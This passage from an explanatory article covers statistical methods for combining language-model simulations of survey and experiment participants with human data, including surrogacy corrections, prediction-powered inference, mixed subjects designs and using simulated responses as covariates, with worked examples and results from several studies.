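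Using this correction for treatments requires a strong form of surrogacy. It assumes that a difference in simulated clicks caused by a new banner means the same as a difference between two customers who saw the old banner. The Upworthy correction also requires surrogacy, but it was at least estimated from many headlines, including some phrased as questions, that had been shown to real readers.

### New treatments

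Spotify's researchers warn that these assumptions are hardest to defend for new treatments. They consider Upworthy close to an ideal case because every treatment is a short text, the outcome is a click, and thousands of similar tests are available. A new layout or pricing model may have no close precedent, and no test on past data can show that surrogacy holds for it.

Training a model on data from a company's own users doesn't necessarily solve this. If the data contain no experimental treatments, the model may predict ordinary behaviour better without learning how people respond to changes. The benefit of training on behaviour also varied in Jung and An's tests outside headlines. It helped predict which short videos people would like, but the trained model was right about how long people watched a video in only about 56% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

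Some new treatments resemble past ones more than others do, however, and a company can measure some of the accuracy the correction loses on a new type. It can leave out one type of past treatment at a time, learn the correction from the others, and compare the corrected effects for the omitted type with those measured in people. If a correction learned without any question headlines works for them, that is some reason to trust it for another change in wording, but much weaker evidence that it would work for a new price.

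The company also has to decide which past experiments belong together. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), Spotify's Mårten Schultzberg, who worked on the headline study, proves that surrogacy can hold perfectly within every experiment even when simulated effects don't predict human effects across experiments. For example, higher simulated scores might go with more clicks in half of the experiments and fewer in the other half. Comparability rules out cases like this, where each experiment has its own valid f but a function learned from one can't be relied on for the next.

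Schultzberg also compared effects across 183 pairs of Upworthy headlines. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and he checked whether a gain in clarity predicted a gain in clicks. After correction for noise, clarity explained only about 2% of the variation in the effects on clicks. His decision rule would have required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale to adopt a headline without a human test, so every headline would have needed a test. The result is little evidence about simulated click rates, because the model was judging clarity, but it shows that past experiments can reveal when a simulated measure is no use for a decision.

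A correction that works can go out of date, because the function f applies to one model at one time, providers regularly replace their models, and readers change too. A company that adopts changes on simulated evidence alone no longer collects the human results that would show when the correction is outdated. Schultzberg therefore recommends still running human experiments on a random share of the changes that the simulation has approved.

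## Moral dilemmas answered by people and models: estimates that do not need the bias to be constant

The headline correction used old human results to adjust a new simulation, so it depended on the old results still applying. A researcher can avoid assuming this, or assuming that the bias is constant, by putting people in every arm of the new experiment and using the simulation only to make the human estimate more precise. David Broska, Michael Howes and Austin van Loon call this a mixed subjects design. In 2025 they demonstrated it on moral dilemmas, combining 10,000 decisions made by people with 100,000 predicted by a language model. Hullman and colleagues, who include Broska, report that the combined data gave unbiased estimates, on average, of how various factors influence these decisions.

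### The estimator

Suppose the city council sends its letter about the congestion charge to a random half of n residents and measures the effect on their support, h. It then simulates the same residents, each in the arm he or she was really in, and calculates the simulated effect, sₙ. Finally, it simulates a much larger sample of N other profiles, which gives a second simulated effect, s_N. The combined estimate is

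estimate = h − w(sₙ − s_N),

where w is a weight, usually between 0 and 1. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. If the human effect is 6 points, the simulated effects are 9 and 10, and the weight is 0.5, the estimate is

6 − 0.5 × (9 − 10) = 6.5.

The simulated effect is a point smaller among the council's participants than in the large sample. The model and the letter are the same in both, so the gap must come from chance, mostly in which residents were assigned to each arm. Perhaps the letter group contains a few too many drivers who would oppose the charge whatever they read. If the model predicts their opposition from their profiles, the effect measured in humans is probably too low for the same reason, and the formula raises it by half a point.

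With a weight of 0, the council ignores the simulation and the estimate stays at 6. A weight of 1 gives 7, the same result as subtracting 3 from the large simulation's 10, where 3 is the amount by which the simulation overstated the effect among the participants.

### Why the bias drops out

In both samples, the simulated effect is on average the human effect plus B₁ − B₀, the difference in bias between the arms. The average gap between the two is therefore

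[(H₁ − H₀) + (B₁ − B₀)] − [(H₁ − H₀) + (B₁ − B₀)] = 0.

This holds for any values of B₁ and B₀. If the council switched to a model that exaggerated the letter's effect by another 20 points, the simulated effects would be 29 and 30, and the estimate would still be 6.5. A slope error does not change the estimate either if the weight is adjusted to match. If the simulation halved every difference, the effects would be 4.5 and 5, and doubling the weight to 1 would again give 6.5.

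The original cancellation argument requires the bias to be the same in both arms. Here the council subtracts one simulation of the experiment from another, so the bias only has to be the same in both samples.

van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, list what this requires. The participants and the simulated profiles must come from the same population, assignment must be random in both samples, and the model must make its predictions without using the participants' answers. The council would also have to keep the model and the prompt the same, since changing either could change the bias.

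Suppose the participants are mostly older residents, for whom the simulated effect averages 9, while the large sample is younger and averages 13. The estimate becomes 6 − 0.5 × (9 − 13) = 8. Recruiting more older residents would not remove the extra 2 points. The council could correct this by reweighting the profiles if it knew how the two groups differed.

Training the model on the participants' answers can cause the same error. A model fine-tuned on them might reproduce the human effect of 6 among those residents but still show 10 for everyone else, and the estimate would again be 8. The problem is much smaller if the training data only included reports of similar experiments, because those reports affect both samples alike and their influence cancels out with the rest of the bias.

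An unbiased method can still give a wrong estimate in any one experiment. van Loon and Kanopka give an artificial example with 200 participants and a true effect of 0.30. The human data alone gave 0.50. Prediction-powered inference with one tuned weight gave about 0.36, and a version that simulates everyone in both arms gave between 0.17 and 0.19. All these estimates are within two standard errors of the true effect.

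### The gain depends on predicting individuals

Researchers choose the weight that makes the estimate most precise. When the simulated sample is very large, the best weight for an arm is the slope of a line that predicts people's answers from their simulated ones. The variance of the arm's estimated average then falls from σ²/n to

(1 − ρ²) × σ²/n,

where σ is the standard deviation of the human answers and ρ is the correlation between people's answers and the simulated ones within the arm. If ρ is the same in both arms, the variance of the treatment effect falls by the same proportion.

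The effective sample size is the number of human participants who would give an equally precise estimate without any simulated data. With a very large simulation, this number is n/(1 − ρ²).

| Correlation with individual answers | Effective sample size of 1,000 people |
| --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 1,042 |
| 0.35 | 1,140 |
| 0.50 | 1,333 |
| 0.70 | 1,961 |
| 0.90 | 5,263 |

The answers of digital twins of two thousand Americans had an average correlation of 0.20 with those of the people they simulated, so using the twins would improve precision about as much as adding 4% more participants.

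This formula doesn't depend on how well the simulation estimates the treatment effect. A model that predicts 40 for every resident without the letter and 46 with it gets the effect exactly right but adds nothing, because its predictions don't distinguish between residents. A model that predicts the letter will reduce support by 20 points could still be useful if it correctly predicts which residents favour the charge. The frontier models that gave identical answers within a condition in the retest of the psychology and management studies would not have helped here, even if their effects had been correct.

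In the moral dilemmas, the 100,000 predicted decisions raised the effective sample size from 10,000 to at most 11,275. About 78 predictions therefore added as much information as one human decision, and the confidence intervals became about 6% narrower. Allowing for the limited number of predictions, this gain corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.35 between predicted and human decisions. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of predictions would have raised the effective sample size only to about 11,400.

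Better models could raise the correlation only so far, because people often answer the same question differently on different days, and no model can predict changes unrelated to anything known about them. If the correlation between people's answers on two occasions is 0.6, even a perfect prediction of each person's usual answer would multiply the effective sample size by only 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. Jessica Hullman points out in her blog post that human labels for texts tend to be less noisy than survey answers, so researchers shouldn't expect surveys to yield the large savings that the same methods have produced in labelling tasks.

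Researchers can also get more out of the predictions they have. If a model predicts people better in one arm than in the other, they can give each arm its own weight:

estimate = [H₁ − w₁(S₁ₙ − S₁_N)] − [H₀ − w₀(S₀ₙ − S₀_N)],

where H₁ and H₀ are now the participants' measured averages, and the other terms are the simulated averages for the same arm in the small and large samples. They can also simulate every profile in the large sample both with and without the treatment. Subtracting a profile's two answers removes whatever they share, so fewer profiles are needed for a precise s_N. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, a 2026 conference paper, derives a family of such estimators that are unbiased even in small samples.

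### A similar gain in two surveys

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tried the correction on response levels rather than treatment effects. They used three questions from two American surveys: how many calories people had consumed in a day, whether they lived better than their parents had, and how well Supreme Court justices keep their politics out of their decisions. Four language models simulated the answers, and the researchers used 100 human answers per question to correct them.

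Without the correction, the average error was between 35% and 86% of the true value, depending on how the researchers prompted or fine-tuned the models. A crude baseline that used the previous day's calories for the diet question and random answers for the other two had an error of 24%, lower than all four methods. With the correction and a tuned weight, the errors fell to between 2.8% and 5.4%.

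Most of that improvement comes from the 100 people. The average weights were about 0.15 for calories, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the corrected estimates were close to what the human answers alone would have given. The average of 100 human answers is already unbiased. On the six-point question about living standards, where the true average was 3.16, the average of 100 answers would typically be off by about 3% if the answers had a standard deviation of 1.2.

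The simulation increased the effective sample size by an average of about 1% to 7%, depending on which of the four methods was used. The largest increase was 14%, for calories, when the model received a description of each person's eating habits based on an earlier food diary. Krsteski and colleagues don't report how much the earlier day's calories would have helped without a language model, so some of this gain may be due to the diary.

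Fixing the weight at 1 reduced the effective sample size by between 32% and 43% on average, equivalent to discarding that share of the human answers. When predictions are poor, a full correction subtracts one noisy number and adds another, which makes the estimate less precise. Tuning prevents most of this loss by moving the weight towards zero.

Krsteski and colleagues also asked how to divide 1,000 human answers to the diet question between fine-tuning and the correction, since the same answers can't be used for both. The error was lowest when they used 20% for fine-tuning and 80% for the correction. Fine-tuning on more answers made the estimates more efficient but less accurate.

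Correcting the overall average can also make the estimates for some groups less accurate. When the researchers shifted all the simulated calorie figures by the same amount, the error fell in six of the seven groups they examined but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% among women. The same applies to treatment effects, so a council that wants to know how the letter affects pensioners needs pensioners in both arms and has to calculate the correction for that group from their answers.

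### Simulated responses as covariates

A covariate is something experimenters know about a participant besides the outcome, such as age or past purchases. Experimenters have long used such information, even when it is imperfect, in regressions that adjust the estimated treatment effect for chance differences between the arms. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) argues that a simulated response can be another covariate.

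Suppose support for the charge is 7 points higher among residents who got the letter than among those who didn't. Using only residents' profiles, the model predicted that the letter group would be 2 points more favourable even without a letter. Among residents in the same arm, each extra point of predicted support goes with half a point more real support. The council should therefore attribute 0.5 × 2 = 1 point of the difference to chance and estimate the letter's effect at 6 points.

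This is prediction-powered inference with the experiment's own participants as the large sample and a weight set by the regression. If the predictions are useless, their coefficient shrinks towards zero and the estimate approaches the plain difference between the arms. Arbour and colleagues call this a "do no harm" property. If the predictions are useful, the variance falls by a fraction ρ², as before. But if the predictions vary as much as the human answers do, a correction with a fixed weight of 1 increases the variance whenever ρ is below 0.5.

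The guarantee is approximate in small experiments, because estimating the regression coefficient introduces a slight bias that disappears as the sample grows. The guarantee also requires the predictions to use only information from before the treatment. Researchers can still mislead themselves by trying different prompts until the adjusted effect looks impressive, so Arbour and colleagues recommend fixing the procedure in advance.

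They tested the method on the organ donation and green electricity experiments from the digital twin studies, each with 600 participants. GPT-5.4 predicted each person's answer under both the opt-in and opt-out defaults. The effects below are in percentage points.

| Method | Organ donation: effect | Change in variance | Green electricity: effect | Change in variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
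| Human answers only | +4.4 | | +24.7 | |
| Twins supply the missing answers | −27.8 | −49% | −19.6 | −13% |
| Correction with a weight of 1 | +7.2 | +36% | +26.9 | +8% |
| Twins' answers as covariates | +4.4 | −3% | +24.7 | −14% |

The second row is a tempting shortcut, in which each participant's twin supplies the answer she would have given in the other arm. If the arms are the same size, the error in the estimated effect is

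½ × (B₁ − B₀),

so this shortcut needs a constant bias after all. In both experiments it got the sign of the effect wrong while reporting smaller standard errors than the human data alone.

These errors imply that the bias differed between the arms by about 64 points for organ donation and 89 for green electricity, which would put the twins' own treatment effects at around −60 points in both. The earlier twins, based on GPT-4.1, did not show such effects, so the new predictions may have a separate fault, such as confusion about which answer means accepting the default. Even so, using the same predictions as covariates left both estimates unchanged and made the one for green electricity noticeably more precise. This method needs the predictions to distinguish between people within each arm, where their correlation with people's answers was 0.37 for green electricity and 0.13 for organ donation.

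The gains were smaller where the researchers already had good data. In a marketing experiment with 42,613 customers, GPT-5.4's predictions of who would visit a shop's website reduced the variance by 1.1%, while an ordinary regression on eight facts about each customer reduced it by 2.9%. In a sample of 5,000 users from a test of a new search ranking, a language model's predictions reduced the variance by 1.3%, the users' behaviour before the test reduced it by 15.5%, and the two together reduced it by 16.4%.

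A company with years of customer records therefore has little to gain from a model's predictions. They may help a researcher more if the trial is small and some of the information is hard to put into a regression, such as interview transcripts. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) tests this use in three case studies. In two more, which had only ordinary numerical data, the model still made informative predictions from its general knowledge.

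The prediction-powered formula estimates the effect on people, because the simulated effects enter only through a gap that averages zero. Arbour and colleagues object that a mixed subjects design estimates an average over a mixed population of people and simulated participants. Their objection would apply if a researcher pooled all the answers and compared the arms.

### Do researchers with enough human data need the simulation?

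One objection to all these methods is that anyone with enough human answers to correct the simulation could just use those answers. Hullman and colleagues raise it, and it is largely right. Human participants in both arms already provide an unbiased estimate of the treatment effect, and the simulation can only make it somewhat more precise. Another 13% will rarely change the conclusion when the human sample is large enough to settle the question, and a very small sample may not contain enough information to choose a good weight.

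Whether predictions save money depends on the price of human responses. Van Loon and Kanopka give an example in which a human response costs $5 and a prediction costs one cent. At those prices, the 1,275 extra human decisions in the moral dilemmas would have cost $6,375, compared with $1,100 for predicting all 110,000 cases. But if each person made ten decisions for the same $5, the extra decisions would have cost about $640, and recruiting more people would have been cheaper than using predictions.

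Most of the money should go to people even when the predictions are much better than those for the moral dilemmas. For a budget of $5,000, van Loon and Kanopka's software recommends 970 participants and 7,500 simulated profiles, each simulated in both arms, which puts 97% of the budget into human responses. The result would be as precise as an experiment with about 1,900 people. The calculation uses artificial predictions that correlate with the human answers at roughly 0.6 to 0.8, about twice the correlation in the moral dilemmas.

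The case for adjusting for predictions is stronger when participants are scarce or expensive, as patients in a medical trial often are, because a few per cent more precision can then justify the extra work. Arbour and colleagues recommend adjusting routinely, since predictions cost little and the regression largely ignores bad ones. Neither argument applies to a company that wants to skip the human experiment. Without people in both arms, it has no h to put into the formula, so it must either assume that the bias is the same in each arm or learn a correction from past experiments.
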